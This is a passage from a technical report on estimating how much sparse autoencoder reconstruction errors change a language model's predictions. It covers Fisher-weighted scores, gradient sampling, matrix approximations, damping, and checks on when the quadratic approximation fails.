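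Low precision can also cause errors in the finite difference. The 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps fewer than three significant digits, so adding 0.0001 to a coordinate of size 1 leaves it unchanged. *FishBack* reports that repeated runs agree to machine precision, which shows that the result is reproducible but not that it is accurate. Second derivatives are even more sensitive to rounding because the formula divides by the step squared, so a step of 0.0001 multiplies any rounding error in the loss by 100 million. Ilin (2025), in *Hessian of Perplexity for Large Language Models by PyTorch autograd (Open Source)*, found that finite-difference Hessians were sensitive to the step size.

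### Random backward passes

Ordinary backpropagation is enough to estimate the score. At each position, the evaluator draws a token y from p, backpropagates the loss on y to h to get the gradient g, and squares gᵀδ. Only the label in the loss is random; the text the model reads stays the same. If the software computes gradients for activations but not for weights, a backward pass takes about as much arithmetic as a partial pass.

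A single draw is very noisy. In the earlier three-token example, with p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the squared term is 0.0225 if the draw is B and 0.0025 otherwise. Its mean is the correct value, 0.0065, but its standard deviation is 0.008. An evaluator would need about 150 draws at that token to reduce the standard error to 10 per cent of the mean. For an average over 10,000 such tokens, one draw per token gives a standard error of 1.2 per cent.

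Confident predictions require many more draws. In the earlier two-token example with a probability of 0.99, it takes about 9,700 draws to reach a standard error of 10 per cent.

Much of this noise is avoidable, because the evaluator doesn't have to draw whole tokens. Let each ε_v be +1 or −1 at random, and backpropagate the vector

w = Σ_v √p_v ε_v (e_v − p)

from the logits, where e_v has a 1 at token v and zeros elsewhere. The average of wwᵀ is exactly F, so the square of wᵀJδ is also an unbiased estimate of δᵀGδ. It is the square of a sum of terms with random signs, and its standard deviation can never exceed √2 times the true value. In the confident example it is only 20 per cent of the true value, so four draws are enough for a standard error of 10 per cent. The computation per draw is the same.

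Either kind of draw includes effects on later positions. If the evaluator draws independently at every position and backpropagates the summed loss, the gradient at position s collects contributions from every prediction it affects. In the average of g_s g_sᵀ, products from two different predictions cancel because the draws are independent, leaving

E[g_s g_sᵀ] = Σ_{t≥s} J_tsᵀ F_t J_ts

This is the matrix G for the total KL divergence caused by an error at position s. One backward pass therefore gives an estimate for every position in the sequence.

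The result also includes interactions between positions if the evaluator adds the terms g_sᵀδ_s over the whole sequence before squaring, because the sum is a random combination of the complete logit changes. Squaring each term before adding leaves the interactions out. Suppose errors at two positions each raise the same later logit difference by 0.1. Together they raise it by 0.2, so the score is proportional to 0.2² = 0.04, but scoring them separately gives 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. If one error raises the difference by 0.1 and the other lowers it by 0.1, the true score is zero, but the separate scores still add up to 0.02.

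The drawback of squaring last is that each sequence yields only one random number. With random-sign draws, that number's standard deviation is at most √2 times the true value for the sequence. Over the 3,200 sequences that Karvonen and colleagues use, the standard error is about 2.5 per cent if the sequences have similar KL divergences, and more if a few are much larger than the rest.

### Reusing gradients for many SAEs

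The gradients from these draws do not depend on the SAE, so an evaluator can compute them once and reuse them for every SAE trained at the same site. This reuse is where the method starts to save compute over patching. A gradient with 4,096 entries takes up 8 KB in 16-bit precision, or about 8 GB for a million tokens. The evaluator also has to keep h to compute new errors, which doubles the storage. Each further draw adds 8 GB.

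A rough operation count shows how much computation this saves. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the second half of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 8 billion operations per token. The encoder of an SAE with 65,536 latents takes 2 × 4,096 × 65,536, or about 0.54 billion, and the decoder adds little because few latents are active.

| Latents in the SAE | Patching (billion operations per token) | Stored gradients (billion operations per token) |
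|---|---|---|
| 65,536 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| About 1 million | 16.6 | 8.6 |
| About 16 million | 145 | 137 |

The saving in computation is large for SAEs of the size used in benchmarks and negligible for the largest ones, whose own encoders take up most of the computation. Computing the gradients takes about as much work as patching one SAE, so the method starts saving computation almost as soon as the gradients are reused. A study like Chanin's, which has many snapshots, would save a lot of computation wherever the snapshots share a site. If every SAE is scored with the same draws, part of the sampling noise is common to all of them and cancels when they are compared.

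Another advantage of storing gradients rather than a matrix is that each g stays paired with the δ from the same token, so the score reflects whether an SAE makes its largest errors at the most sensitive tokens.

The same file can help to rank features. Let d_j be the decoder direction of latent j and a_j its value. Setting the latent to zero changes the error to δ − a_j d_j, so the estimated change in δᵀGδ is

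(gᵀδ − a_j gᵀd_j)² − (gᵀδ)²

Multiplying g by the decoder matrix gives gᵀd_j for all latents at once, so one matrix product per token would replace the thousands of separate ablations in Delisle and Tan's ranking. But the estimates are poor for rare features. A latent active on one token in 100,000 appears only about ten times in a million tokens, and the noise in each estimate can be larger than the change being estimated. The noise comes from the product of gᵀδ and gᵀd_j in the formula, which varies from draw to draw even when it averages to zero.

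Evaluators who store gradients in 16 bits should do the multiplication and squaring in 32 bits. The smallest positive number in the standard 16-bit format is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so the square of 0.0001 rounds to zero.

### Replacing G with a stored matrix

An evaluator can go further and replace the gradients with one matrix, averaged over tokens. The average E[G] takes up 67 MB in total, and scoring an SAE then requires only the average of δδᵀ. But this drops the pairing between errors and sensitivities. The size of the resulting mistake is

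E[δᵀGδ] − Σ_ij E[G_ij] E[δ_i δ_j] = Σ_ij Cov(G_ij, δ_i δ_j)

where the covariance is taken over tokens. It is zero if the error and the sensitivity vary independently. In the earlier comparison of SAEs C and D, this term is why the average matrix missed the extra harm that D does.

Xu derives a similar covariance for quantisation, which rounds a model's weights to a few bits. This covariance is between the squared length of the gradient and the squared activation in each input channel. In Xu's simulations, ranking channels by activation size alone recovered only 38.9 per cent of the most sensitive channels when gradient lengths varied widely between tokens, while ranking them with gradient weights recovered over 99 per cent. The simulations used synthetic data and concerned weight quantisation, so they show only that the effect can be large.

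Quantisation researchers have the most experience with averaged matrices at scale. The method closest to SAE evaluation comes from Song, Lee and colleagues (2026), who add a small correction to each quantised layer in *Align, Then Correct*. The error originates in the weights, but their matrix describes how the loss reacts to changes in a layer's output, which is an activation. The Hessian for this output varies with every token, so they replace it with an average empirical Fisher matrix. They ran the computation on a single 40 GB A100 GPU for models with up to 8 billion parameters.

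The number of tokens needed for such an average depends on its use. Song and colleagues used 262,144 tokens in one stage of their method and 8,192 in another. An average of N gradient outer products has rank at most N, so for a matrix with 4,096 rows, 8,192 tokens are only twice the minimum needed for full rank. If the true matrix were the identity, whose eigenvalues all equal 1, the estimated eigenvalues would range from about 0.09 to 2.9 with 8,192 independent gradients and from 0.77 to 1.27 with 262,144, according to the Marchenko–Pastur law from random-matrix theory. Real estimates are probably less accurate, because real gradients have heavier tails and neighbouring tokens are related.

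These distortions matter less when scoring an SAE. The estimate of δᵀE[G]δ is unbiased even when individual eigenvalues are far off, as long as the SAE's errors do not depend on the sampled gradients. But the estimate can be biased if an evaluator uses the same matrix to choose directions and to measure them. Song and colleagues found this problem in the related quantities that determine their corrections. When they fitted the leading directions on one half of the calibration text and measured them again on the other half, 99.3 per cent of the values were smaller. The gap narrowed with four times as much text. An evaluator who chooses the most harmful directions should likewise report their scores on different tokens from those used to choose them.

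#### Diagonal approximations

Keeping only the diagonal of the average matrix reduces its size from 67 MB to 16 KB, but discards every interaction between coordinates. Suppose G has 1 in both diagonal positions and −1 in both off-diagonal ones. The error (1, 1) then has no effect on the output and the error (1, −1) scores 4, but the diagonal alone gives both a score of 2.

Some evidence from weight space supports this shortcut. Ilin computed exact Hessian blocks for small subsets of the weights of OPT-125M, a model with 125 million parameters, and found them approximately diagonal. The finding doesn't carry over to the residual stream, which has no preferred coordinates. Rotating the coordinates turns a diagonal matrix with unequal entries into one with off-diagonal terms, and nothing about the model's behaviour favours the rotation in which G is diagonal.

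Ilin estimates the diagonal with Hutchinson's method, which draws a vector v of random signs, computes Hv, multiplies the two entry by entry, and averages over draws. This avoids storing the matrix, but the off-diagonal entries in each row add noise to that row's diagonal estimate. If G had a single sensitive direction spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates, the noise in one draw would be 64 times the true value, and reducing it to 10 per cent of the true value would take about 400,000 draws. Squaring the entries of the random gradients from the previous method gives the same diagonal with noise of at most √2 times the true value per draw, so it is better for the Fisher matrix. Hutchinson's method remains useful for the full Hessian, which is not an average of squared gradients.

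The Hessian is much smaller for an activation than for the weights in Ilin's report. One 768 × 768 attention matrix in OPT-125M contains 589,824 weights, so its Hessian has nearly 350 billion entries. Ilin therefore computed only blocks of up to 1,800 × 1,800, using four A100 GPUs. The Hessian with respect to one activation vector in the same model is only 768 × 768. An evaluator could compute it exactly for a few hundred tokens and use the results to check an approximation that takes less compute.

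#### Low-rank approximations

A low-rank approximation keeps the r most sensitive directions of G and their eigenvalues. *FishBack* does this separately for each activation, with r = 50:

1. Draw 70 random vectors and multiply each by G. The 20 extra vectors make it less likely that the method misses a sensitive direction.
2. Find 70 perpendicular directions that span the results.
3. Multiply each of these directions by G, which gives a 70 × 70 matrix describing G within that subspace.
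4. Compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the small matrix and keep the leading 50.

The decomposition takes 140 multiplications by G, each consisting of two partial forward passes and one backward pass. The paper reports the total as roughly 280 partial forward passes, or about 420 if each backward pass is counted as one more. *FishBack* uses the decomposition because steering requires the inverse of G. An evaluator who only wants δᵀGδ for a known error can skip it.

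The *FishBack* method is too slow to run on every token when evaluating SAEs. The 450 test cases on Llama 3 8B took 10.8 GPU-hours, or about 1.4 minutes each, including the steering. At that rate, a million tokens would take 24,000 GPU-hours. Storing the 50 directions in 16-bit precision would take 410 KB per token, 50 times as much as storing a gradient. The method also measures only the next-token prediction at the steered position, so its G omits the effects on later tokens.

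Whether 50 directions are enough depends on the model and the layer. *FishBack* measures the effective rank of G, the number of directions that share most of the total sensitivity. For GPT-2 small, it computes the whole spectrum and finds that the median rises from 18 at layer 3 to 131 at layer 11, so 50 directions would leave out a lot of the sensitivity in the later layers. For Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, the medians are between 3 and 6, but *FishBack* computes them inside the 50-direction subspace, so they don't account for any sensitivity outside it.

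Picozzi found that in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, the eigenvalues of the output Fisher matrix fall roughly in proportion to 1/rank between ranks 2 and 80. If that pattern continued through all 4,096 directions, the first 50 would hold only 51 per cent of the total, which is a reason for caution. However, Picozzi measured the eigenvalues at the model's final read-out rather than at a middle layer, and *FishBack*'s figures suggest that G is more concentrated at earlier layers, so the two results are compatible.

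The discarded directions matter more for SAEs than for steering, because an SAE's error may lie mostly in them. Suppose the retained directions have a sensitivity of 1 and the others 0.001, and that 0.1 per cent of a squared error of 10 lies in the retained directions. The retained directions then contribute 0.01 to the score and the discarded ones about the same, so the approximation misses about half of the total. The evaluator can check how much sensitivity was discarded with little computation, because the average squared length of the random gradients equals the sum of all the eigenvalues of G, and subtracting the retained eigenvalues leaves the remainder. Spreading this remainder evenly over the discarded directions is still an approximation, but it includes their error in the score.

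For the 8B models, *FishBack* also keeps only the 1,000 most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. Even its "exact" GPT-2 calculation keeps only 5,000. This is usually harmless, but if the discarded tokens have a combined probability of 1 per cent and the error raises all their logits by 1 relative to the rest, dropping them lowers the variance by about 0.01, more than the whole score in the three-token example. For a single known error, the full sum over the vocabulary takes little enough computation that no tokens need to be dropped.

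#### Kronecker factors

Quantisation papers often use a Kronecker-factored matrix for a different purpose, to approximate the curvature matrix for a layer's weights. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, the full curvature matrix would have about 280 trillion entries. The approximation replaces it with two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, one averaging xxᵀ over the layer's inputs x and the other averaging ggᵀ over its output gradients g. Together they take up 134 MB.

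Approximating the average of x²g² by the average of x² times the average of g² ignores any relationship between the inputs x and the gradients g. Suppose one token has x² = 1 and g² = 1, and another has x² = 9 and g² = 9. The average product is 41, but the approximation gives 25. If the larger input instead coincides with the smaller gradient, the average product is 9 and the approximation still gives 25.

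*Beyond Scalar Sensitivity* (Yoshida and Ichikawa, 2026) uses Kronecker factors to decide how many bits each weight matrix should get. It describes its measure as using the full Kronecker-factored Hessian, but its algorithm collects the diagonals of the two factors in one forward and backward pass and stores only those. Other papers that mention Kronecker factors may also use much less than the full factors.

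They also prove how inaccurate it can be to replace a matrix with a single number. Applied to activations, their argument implies that the best score of the form c‖δ‖² can differ from δᵀGδ by a factor of up to √κ, where κ is G's largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest. *FishBack*'s values of κ for GPT-2 small, between 5 × 10⁷ and 10⁸, give a factor of 7,000 to 10,000. This is the worst case over all possible errors. Real SAE errors mix many directions, so the factor of 2 to 4.5 that Gurnee found between SAE errors and random ones is a better guide to typical differences.

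At a single position, G is only d × d and has nothing to factor, but Kronecker factors could help with whole sequences. Stacking the errors at 128 positions gives a vector with 524,288 entries, and its full matrix would take 1.1 TB. An evaluator could approximate that matrix as the Kronecker product of a 128 × 128 matrix for pairs of positions and a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix for directions. This assumes that every pair of positions interacts through the same directions, which seems unlikely because attention heads move different information depending on the context. Summing gᵀδ over the sequence before squaring avoids this assumption and needs no matrix.

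Yoshida and Ichikawa face a similar problem with interactions between errors in adjacent layers. Whether two errors cancel depends on their signs, which they do not know when planning the bit widths, so they use an upper bound to choose candidates and then measure the actual loss. SAE evaluators already know the errors and their signs, so they do not need the bound.

#### Costs side by side

The table assumes d = 4,096 and does not count the original run, which every method needs. All the methods except patching omit terms beyond second order.

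| Method | Setup | Work in the language model for each SAE | Storage | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | None | 1 partial pass over the text | None | Nothing |
| Exact δᵀGδ | None | About 1 partial pass, or 2 with central differences | None | Nothing further |
| Stored random gradients | 1 backward pass over the text per draw | None | 8 KB per token per draw | Precision, through sampling noise |
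| Rank-50 matrix per token | About 420 passes for each token | None | 410 KB per token | Less sensitive directions |
| Full matrix per token | 4,096 Jacobian-vector products for each token | None | 67 MB per token | Interactions between positions |
| Average matrix | 1 backward pass over the text per draw | None | 67 MB in total | Differences between tokens, and their link to δ |
| Average diagonal | 1 backward pass over the text per draw | None | 16 KB in total | The same, plus off-diagonal terms |

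Stored random gradients look like the best compromise for comparing many SAEs at one site. They keep the variation between tokens and the effects on later positions. Their only additional error shrinks with more text or more draws.

### Rank deficiency and damping

G usually has many eigenvalues at or near zero. This is harmless for scoring, because a small error along the corresponding eigenvectors barely changes the next-token probabilities and should score close to zero. It is a problem only for methods that invert G, since dividing by a tiny eigenvalue magnifies rounding errors. Calculations in 32-bit precision cannot reliably resolve eigenvalues more than about seven orders of magnitude below the largest, and *FishBack* reports roughly that spread for GPT-2.

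The usual remedy is damping, which replaces G with G + αI. Papers set α in different ways. *FishBack* uses the median positive eigenvalue, so α changes with the scale of the activations and the steering direction does not depend on their units. For the output matrix, Song and colleagues use 1 per cent of the average diagonal entry in one stage and 1 per cent of the largest eigenvalue in the other.

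Setting α to 1 per cent of the largest eigenvalue of G can make it much larger than setting it to 1 per cent of the average diagonal entry. Suppose G has 4,096 eigenvalues and the largest makes up half of their sum. The largest is then 2,048 times the average diagonal entry, and 1 per cent of it is about 20 times that average. For a random error δ, δᵀGδ averages ‖δ‖² times the average diagonal entry, so the damping term α‖δ‖² would be about 20 times as large as the undamped score. An evaluator who reused this damped matrix to score SAEs would mostly be measuring squared error. With α at 1 per cent of the average diagonal entry, the damping term would add only 1 per cent to the score.

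An SAE evaluator needs the inverse of G only for questions such as which correction to a reconstruction restores a given logit while disturbing the other predictions least. The conjugate gradient method can answer this without forming G. It solves (G + αI)x = b by refining x through repeated matrix-vector multiplications. Picozzi states that for a fixed relative damping and tolerance, the worst-case number of iterations does not depend on the model's width. This follows from the standard bound of about ½√κ ln(2/tolerance) iterations, where κ is the condition number of G + αI. If α is a fraction c of G's largest eigenvalue, κ is at most 1 + 1/c whatever the size of the matrix. With c = 0.01 and a tolerance of one in a million, the bound is about 73 iterations, or 219 passes if each multiplication takes three. With c = 0.0001, it rises to about 725 iterations. Stronger damping therefore lowers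 the bound but also makes the solution less sensitive to G's small eigenvalues.

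## Testing whether the approximation holds at the size of real errors

All the weightings so far use derivatives at the original activation h, so they are accurate only for small enough errors, and SAE errors can be large. In the research log on Pythia models, the errors at k = 8 averaged more than half the length of the activation. Even a normalised error of 0.04 means an error one fifth as long as h.

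The three-token example shows how much the size of an error can affect the approximation. With probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and logit changes (0.1, −0.1, 0), half the Fisher form was 0.00325 nats and the exact KL divergence was 0.00315 nats, a difference of 3 per cent. Making the error ten times as long, with logit changes of (1, −1, 0), raises half the Fisher form 100-fold to 0.325 nats. The exact KL divergence is then only 0.231 nats, so the approximation is 41 per cent too high.

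The opposite error, with logit changes (−1, 1, 0), has the same score, because reversing δ leaves δᵀGδ unchanged. Its exact KL divergence is 0.396 nats, so the score is 18 per cent too low. The first error raises the probability of token A, which was already 0.7, while the opposite error cuts it by more than half and makes B the top prediction.

If the two errors were equally common, the average KL divergence would be 0.313 nats, and the score would be only 4 per cent too high. An average over many tokens can therefore be fairly accurate even when the individual scores are not. But SAE errors tend to point against the activation, so patching removes more than it adds. If the activations are centred and no overall rescaling of the reconstructions would reduce the squared error, δᵀĥ averages to zero. Because h = ĥ − δ, the average of δᵀh is then minus the average of ‖δ‖².

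*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments by Jack Lindsey in which setting a latent to zero affected the model's performance much more than doubling it. The two changes have the same size and opposite directions, so any score of the form δᵀMδ gives them the same value. Part of the gap may come from the gradient term of the loss, which changes sign between them. Lindsey also found that dampening a latent changed the output distribution almost as much as removing it. Under a quadratic form, halving a latent would have only a quarter of the effect of removing it.

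### The scaling check

An evaluator can test the approximation on the SAE's own errors by shrinking them and watching how the KL divergence changes.

1. Take a few hundred sequences and compute δ and ½δᵀGδ at the positions of interest.
2. For ε = 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, patch in h + εδ and measure the KL divergence.
3. Divide each result by ε² and plot it against ε.

If the quadratic form holds, the plot is a flat line at ½δᵀGδ. For the two large errors in the three-token example, the plotted values are:

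| ε | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL/ε² for logit changes (1, −1, 0) | 0.320 | 0.315 | 0.305 | 0.275 | 0.231 |
| KL/ε² for logit changes (−1, 1, 0) | 0.330 | 0.335 | 0.345 | 0.370 | 0.396 |

Both rows approach 0.325 as ε shrinks. The left end of the plot tests the calculation. If it does not approach ½δᵀGδ, either the code has a mistake or the score and the patched run cover different effects, for example because only one includes later positions. The right end shows how well the approximation works for the full error.

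A falling line means the KL divergence grows more slowly than ε², so the score is too high, while a rising line means the score is too low. If the KL divergence grows in proportion to ε, each doubling of ε halves the plotted value. The line must fall eventually in a transformer with a final normalisation layer, because this layer divides the activation by its length. Once εδ is much longer than h, lengthening it further barely changes the normalised vector.

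If small changes have no effect on the model's output but larger ones change it sharply, the line has a hump. Suppose the KL divergence is zero up to ε = 0.3 and then increases linearly. The plotted value stays at zero until 0.3, peaks at 0.6 and then declines. The score for this error would be zero, regardless of the full reconstruction's effect.

Plotting the KL divergence without dividing by ε² makes these patterns hard to see. Every quadratic curve looks flat at first, since at ε = 0.1 it has reached only 1 per cent of its value at ε = 1. An apparent plateau at small ε is therefore not evidence against the quadratic form.

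Rounding can distort the left end of the plot, where ε is small. If the full error has a KL divergence of 0.1 nats, the divergence at ε = 0.05 is about 0.00025 nats. Storing logits between 16 and 32 in bfloat16 can by itself introduce a KL divergence of around 0.001 nats. Dividing this by ε² produces a steep rise towards ε = 0 that comes from rounding rather than the model, so the evaluator should run the check in 32-bit precision.

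Plotting the median and some outer percentiles over tokens next to the mean also helps, because the mean can stay flat while the lines for individual tokens rise and fall. If the score covers the errors at all positions together, the evaluator should scale all of them by the same ε. Five patched runs on 20,000 tokens require 100,000 token evaluations, about a quarter of the number needed to patch one SAE on the 410,000 tokens that Karvonen and colleagues use.

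An inaccurate score can still rank SAEs correctly if it is wrong by a similar factor for all of them. Suppose two SAEs have scores of 0.10 and 0.08 nats. If the measured KL divergence is 0.7 times the score for both, the order stays the same, but if it is 0.7 times the score for the first and 1.2 times for the second, the measured values are 0.070 and 0.096 nats, and the order reverses. The evaluator should therefore run the check on every type of SAE in the comparison.

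### Evidence from small steps

In Picozzi's 99 comparisons, described earlier, the median ratio of measured to predicted KL divergence was 1.000. Picozzi used steps small enough to count as local, so the result supports the formula and the code for small steps. Even at that size, one prediction was too low by about a fifth.

*FishBack* instead derives a radius within which the quadratic form is accurate. If m is the smallest positive eigenvalue of G, the quadratic term for a step of length r is at least ½mr², provided that the step has no component along directions where G is zero. If the remainder is at most Cr³, then keeping the relative error below η requires

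r ≤ ηm / (2C)

This radius is a worst-case guarantee and can be extremely small because m is tiny. In GPT-2 small, m is tens of millions of times smaller than the largest eigenvalue. An error that lies mostly in sensitive directions has a much larger quadratic term, so the approximation can remain accurate well outside the radius.

*FishBack* checks accuracy on small synthetic models with 4 to 16 dimensions. The median step was 82 to 1,183 times the radius, depending on the model, yet the calculated steering direction stayed close to the one that exactly minimised the KL divergence. This is reassuring for steering, which needs a direction, but an SAE score needs the KL value, which *FishBack* notes becomes inaccurate much sooner than the direction.

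Removing single SAE features gives a more realistic test. Picozzi took a TopK SAE with k = 32 at layer 12 of Pythia 410M and zeroed active latents one at a time, for a total of 303 ablations across 57 features. The Spearman correlation between ½δᵀGδ and the exact KL divergence was 0.997. Each ablation removed a real feature's full contribution, so the quadratic form can evidently rank changes of this kind very well.

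This result applies only partly to reconstruction errors, for two reasons. A Spearman correlation depends only on rank order, so it would be the same if every score were 30 per cent too high. Changing a single feature also usually alters the activation less than a whole reconstruction error does. If an activation consisted of 32 perpendicular contributions of equal length, each would be about 18 per cent as long as the activation. Real contributions are unequal, and the largest can be much longer than that.

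### Evidence from large steps

The predictions become less accurate as the steps grow. For each of several steering targets, Picozzi compared two ways of achieving the same change, one following the plain gradient and the other using G to reduce side effects. G predicts how many times more KL divergence the plain method causes. At three increasing step sizes, the measured ratio averaged 0.918, 0.860 and 0.755 of the predicted ratio, and this fraction fell as the steps grew in all 11 models.

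A predicted tenfold difference would thus shrink to about 7.6-fold at the largest step, which would not change the order, but a predicted difference of 20 per cent might well disappear. Because these figures are ratios of two KL divergences, they don't show whether the plain step did less harm than expected or the other step did more.

In GPT-2, the approximation can break down abruptly. Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel reported in 2024 that the model's activations sit on "activation plateaus", regions where small changes barely affect the output. Giglemiani and colleagues repeated the experiment on 1,000 prompts of ten tokens. They moved the last token's activation at layer 1 towards a target in steps of 0.5, up to a length of 50, and measured how far the activation after the final layer moved.

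The final activation moved slowly at first and then jumped. The steepest change came on average at step 41 when the target was another real activation, and at step 52 when it was a random point with the same mean and covariance. A typical activation length of about 56 allows only a rough comparison between these steps and SAE errors, because the figures come from different models and layers.

| Perturbation | Length relative to the activation |
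|---|---|
| SAE error with a normalised error of 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Steepest change, towards a real activation (GPT-2, layer 1) | 0.37 |
| Steepest change, towards a random point (GPT-2, layer 1) | 0.47 |
| SAE errors at k = 8 (Pythia 70M and 410M, middle layer) | 0.51–0.58 |

A good SAE's error could therefore stay on the plateau while a very sparse SAE's error goes past the edge. Derivatives at h measure only the plateau's gentle slope. Suppose the final activation moves at a rate of 1 over the first half of the error and 5 over the second half. The total movement is 3, but the Jacobian at h predicts 1. Since the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of this movement, the score would be about nine times too low.

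The plateaus also make h an unusual point at which to take derivatives. They surround activations that the model produces, but not random points with the same mean and covariance, and they were less pronounced around sums of SAE latents designed to resemble real activations. Sensitivity may therefore be lower at h than at most nearby points, in which case the Fisher form would underestimate the effect of errors that leave the plateau.

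These results may not fully apply to SAE errors. A step towards another activation also removes part of the original one, which adds to the step's effect. The plateaus are also clearest in the distance between final activations. Giglemiani and colleagues chose this measure because KL plots tend to obscure the plateaus. That would be expected if KL divergence grows roughly as the square of the distance, since squaring flattens the start of any curve.

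*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* took the directions of actual SAE errors at layer 6 and varied their length from 0 to 101, at every position in about 2 million tokens. Two real activations at this layer are 81.59 apart on average. For ordinary SAEs, the mean KL divergence was nearly flat at first and then grew roughly in a straight line, close to the curve for the covariance-matched baseline. A quadratic form can fit the flat start but not the straight section, so a score fitted to the short lengths could be too low where the curve first steepens and too high further out.

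The curves for end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to keep the KL divergence low, instead stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then spiked. An evaluator who measured sensitivity only at short lengths would miss the spike. This may matter little in practice, because the training objective discourages errors beyond that length. The paper also reports that sparsity affects these SAEs in opposite ways at short and long lengths, although its description of the short range is inconsistent. If the reversal is real, a local score would rank the longer errors in the wrong order.

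Neither GPT-2 study compared its curves with ½δᵀGδ, so the curves show where a quadratic approximation is likely to fail but not how large its error would be. Both studies also rely partly on averages. In Giglemiani and colleagues' experiments, the location of the steepest change had a standard deviation of about ten steps, so averaging over prompts turns many sharp jumps into one smooth rise.

For larger models, *FishBack* provides indirect evidence. On Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, it computed the Jacobian once, at the original activation h, and reused it for 30 steering steps that raised the probability of a target concept to as much as 0.9. At the early and middle layers, the method caused significantly fewer side effects than the competing methods in most comparisons. At the deepest layers, almost none of the differences were significant. The Jacobian at h can therefore remain useful over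 large changes in the output. This evidence again concerns the choice of direction, so it doesn't show whether the KL value is accurate for an 8B model.

### Corrections and their cost

If the scaling check fails, an evaluator can take derivatives at other points on the line from h to ĥ. Let K(t) be the KL divergence after patching in h + tδ. Both K and its first derivative are zero at t = 0, so Taylor's theorem gives the exact value for the full error:

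K(1) = ∫₀¹ (1 − t) K″(t) dt

The Fisher form at h replaces K″(t) with its value at t = 0. The factor 1 − t gives more weight to the early part of the line, so its centre of mass is at t = 1/3 rather than at the midpoint. If the logits are a linear function of h, K″(t) is exactly the Fisher form at h + tδ, so the best single point at which to evaluate the Fisher form is one third of the way from h to h + δ.

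Curvature in the later layers changes where the Fisher form should be evaluated, because K″(t) then includes a term that the Fisher form omits. A third-order expansion shows that the midpoint is the right choice when this is the only source of third-order error. In the earlier example with logit difference s = h + h²/2 and δ = 0.1, the Fisher form gives 0.00138 nats at the midpoint, which matches the exact value, and 0.00125 at h. Real transformers have both kinds of curvature, so no single point is correct in general.

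Averaging gradients along the line avoids this problem. At t, the gradient of the KL divergence with respect to the activation is J_tᵀ(q_t − p), where q_t is the patched distribution and J_t the Jacobian at that point. The fundamental theorem of calculus gives

K(1) = δᵀ ∫₀¹ J_tᵀ(q_t − p) dt

Because the gradient at the start is zero, Simpson's rule approximates the integral with two thirds of the gradient at the midpoint plus one sixth of the gradient at ĥ. The table shows each method applied to the two large errors, with a backward pass counted as one partial pass.

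| Method | KL estimate for (1, −1, 0) | KL estimate for (−1, 1, 0) | Partial passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher form at h | 0.325 | 0.325 | About 1 |
| Fisher form one third of the way | 0.226 | 0.411 | About 2 |
| Fisher form at the midpoint | 0.182 | 0.435 | About 2 |
| Gradients averaged with Simpson's rule | 0.231 | 0.396 | 4 |
| Patching | 0.231 | 0.396 | 1 |

Patching is the best way to measure the total KL divergence, since it is exact and takes the least computation. The averaged gradients are worth computing only to find out how much each part of the error contributes. Multiplying each component of δ by the corresponding component of the averaged gradient gives shares that add up to the total, apart from a small integration error. On an activation plateau, averaging over three points may miss a sudden jump, but the evaluator can detect this by comparing the sum of the shares with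 the patched value.

The Fisher form at h may divide up the error well enough even when its total is wrong. With logit changes of (1, −1, 0), it attributes 54 per cent of the KL divergence to the change in token A and 46 per cent to the change in token B. The averaged gradients give 56 and 44 per cent. An evaluator could therefore patch once to get the total and use the Fisher form to split it. This would not work for an error that crosses the edge of a plateau, because the directions that matter beyond the edge may have little effect at h.

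All corrections along the line require new derivatives for every SAE, because the points on the line depend on δ. The evaluator can no longer reuse gradients stored at h, which is a drawback when comparing many SAEs. Recomputing derivatives also does not guarantee better results. *FishBack* found that updating the Jacobian at each steering step took about 30 times as much computation and was less accurate than keeping the original one, which it attributes to noise in the repeated estimates. This finding may not apply here, because *FishBack* estimates the leading directions of G from random vectors, a source of noise that an evaluator avoids by calculating gradients for a known δ.

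For large comparisons, keeping the stored gradients and patching each SAE on a small random sample of the sequences is more practical. The average KL divergence minus the average score on the sample is then added to the average score over the whole text. Suppose an SAE's average score is 0.12 nats on the whole text, and on the sample its average score is 0.13 nats and its average KL divergence is 0.10 nats. The corrected estimate is 0.12 + (0.10 − 0.13) = 0.09 nats. Patching 5 per cent of the text takes 5 per cent of the computation needed to patch all of it, and the estimate has no systematic error, however badly the quadratic form fits. It is more precise than the sample's KL divergence alone only if the difference between KL divergence and score varies less from sequence to sequence than the KL divergence does.

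## Comparing weighted error and R-squared as predictors of loss

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of how well R² and weighted scores predict the measured loss increase across many trained SAEs, which would be needed to justify replacing R². The nearest results come from randomly perturbing GPT-2's activations and from removing single features of one Pythia SAE. A research log contains a February 2026 proposal for the comparison but no results.

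### Random perturbations in GPT-2

Olmo and colleagues tested how well the length of a perturbation predicts its effect on the loss. They added vectors in uniformly random directions to GPT-2's activations and measured the change in cross-entropy. At each setting, they drew the lengths from a uniform distribution with a standard deviation of half the mean, so the longest perturbations were about 14 times as long as the shortest.

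The Spearman correlation between a perturbation's length and the change in loss was generally weak. The size of the first-order term, |gᵀδ|, generally correlated more strongly with the change in loss, especially in later layers and for small perturbations. The effect of a perturbation could vary by up to a factor of 1,000 depending on its direction. The paper's text describes perturbing MLP outputs, but the figure caption also mentions the residual stream after each layer.

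These results are weaker evidence about R² than they seem, because both findings would appear even in a model whose KL divergence was equally sensitive in every direction. For a small perturbation δ, the loss change on one token is about gᵀδ, where g is the loss gradient. This equals ‖g‖‖δ‖ times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. In a random direction that cosine is often close to zero, so perturbations of the same length have very different effects. Even if every token had a gradient of the same length, the correlation between log length and log loss change would be only about 0.5 for the lengths in this experiment. Among 400 random directions, the largest first-order effect would typically be about 1,000 times the smallest.

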